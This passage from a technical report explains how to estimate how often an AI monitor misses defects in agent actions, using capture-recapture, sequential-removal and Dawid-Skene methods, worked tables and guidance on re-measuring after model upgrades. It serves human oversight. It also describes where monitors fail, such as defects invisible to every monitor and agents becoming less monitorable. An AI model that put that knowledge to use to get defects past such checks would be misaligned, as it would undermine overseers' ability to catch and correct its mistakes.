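The 1983 paper assumes that errors are independent and all equally easy for a given reader to find. It ends by noting that errors may fall into categories that are easier or harder to detect. One can estimate each category separately, but only if the categories are recognizable. For example, suppose that 20 of 100 defects are invisible to both of two monitors, and that each monitor independently catches 90% of the rest. Each catches 72, and about 65 of those are caught by both. The formula then estimates a total of 80 defects, with less than one undetected, when the monitors have actually missed about 21.

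For four or more inspectors, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models*, a study of software inspection, recommends a jackknife estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it estimates the total as the number of distinct defects found plus a little less than the number that only one inspector found. If many defects had only one finder, probably many others had none. The method helps account for hard defects, but not for those that no monitor can find, because they don't affect the counts.

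Inspectors can also work one after another. In *Sequential Defect Removal Sampling*, each inspector marks or corrects the defects they find before the next one begins, and the number each finds is used to estimate how many remain. In the simplest version, two equally good passes find *n*₁ and *n*₂ defects, and the estimated total is *n*₁²/(*n*₁ − *n*₂). Embrey described ball-bearing inspectors who found 63% of the defects on the first pass and a further 16% on the second. For every 100 defects, this formula would give a total of about 84, with only five left, when 21 actually remained. The estimate is too low because the second pass found few defects mainly because those remaining were harder to find, not because few were left.

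Methods that estimate AI judges' errors from their agreement have a similar weakness. A standard one, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, usually assumes that judges' errors are independent given the right answer. When Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate how often two models accepted the same false claim about a film review, it underestimated the rate for most pairs of models. They also proved that, without labels or further assumptions, no method can rule out that every claim both models accept is false.

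### From the miss rate to the outgoing defect rate

Uncertainty about the miss rate has a larger effect than the formula *pβ* suggests, because a developer who doesn't know the miss rate usually doesn't know the base rate either. What the developer does know, after reviewing the flags, is the number of defects that the monitor caught. The number released is then

defects released = defects caught × *β* / (1 − *β*)

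The table applies this to the example's 83 caught defects. The first and third rows use the limits of the interval for Anthropic's classifier, and the last row uses that classifier's miss rate in the outside test on vague requests.

| Miss rate | Estimated total defects | Estimated defects released | Outgoing defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4% | 92 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 17% | 100 | 17 | 0.17% |
| 29.7% | 118 | 35 | 0.36% |
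| 70.3% | 279 | 196 | 2.0% |

The upper limit of the interval for the miss rate is about three times the lower limit, but the number of defects released varies fourfold across that interval. A higher miss rate means both that a larger share of defects gets through and that there were more defects to begin with. The last row shows that using a miss rate from the wrong kind of traffic can cause a much larger error than the small sample does.

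Recent statistical work on AI judges addresses the part of this uncertainty that comes from small samples. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each set of labelled cases before calculating an interval for a corrected defect rate. A monitor that caught 20 out of 20 known defects would then have an estimated miss rate of 4.5% rather than zero, which is sensible because 20 successes can't show that a monitor never fails.

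A developer can also estimate the total defect rate and subtract the rate of defects the monitor caught. The two methods described in the earlier discussion of apparent rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction and PPI++, can estimate the total, but both need labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared them and, according to Fiedler's summary, found that PPI++ gave more precise estimates, especially with poor judges.

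### When to measure again

A miss rate describes how one monitor performs on one model's mistakes in one kind of traffic. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, one verifier caught a weak model's wrong answers at four times the rate it caught a stronger model's. A developer who upgrades the model but keeps using the old miss rate could therefore be badly wrong, even with the same monitor.

A monitor's miss rate is easier to re-estimate after replacing the monitor than after replacing the agent. As Fiedler notes, the developer can run a new monitor on the existing labelled cases without new human labels. A new agent makes different mistakes, which the developer has to collect and label. New users or tasks also require new labelled cases. This is a problem because developers may change agents often, and labelling is the expensive part.

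Small test sets will often fail to reveal a change in the monitor's miss rate. Suppose the monitor misses 17% of the old agent's defects and 30% of a new agent's. If the developer tests it on 52 defects from each agent, the difference will be statistically significant only about a third of the time. To detect the difference four times out of five, the developer would need about 160 defects from each.

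Fiedler recommends checking whether a judge's quality, measured as 1 − *α* − *β*, differs between two models before using the same error rates for both. But finding no clear difference doesn't prove that sharing the rates is safe. On mathematics questions, Mistral Large's quality as a judge did not differ significantly between answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. With shared error rates, Gemma appeared 8.9 percentage points less accurate than Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero, but it was actually 0.3 points more accurate. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough difference in judge quality made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

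*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A miss rate measured on last year's model is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for this year's, which is another reason to measure again.

The flags alone can't show whether this has happened. Suppose that after an upgrade the number of caught defects falls from 83 to 42 per 10,000 actions. The new agent may be producing half as many defects, in which case the monitor now misses about nine. It may instead be producing as many as before, but in a form the monitor catches less often. The monitor would then be missing 58 defects, a miss rate of 58%. A strong review of 1,000 randomly chosen passed actions would find about one defect in the first case and about six in the second.
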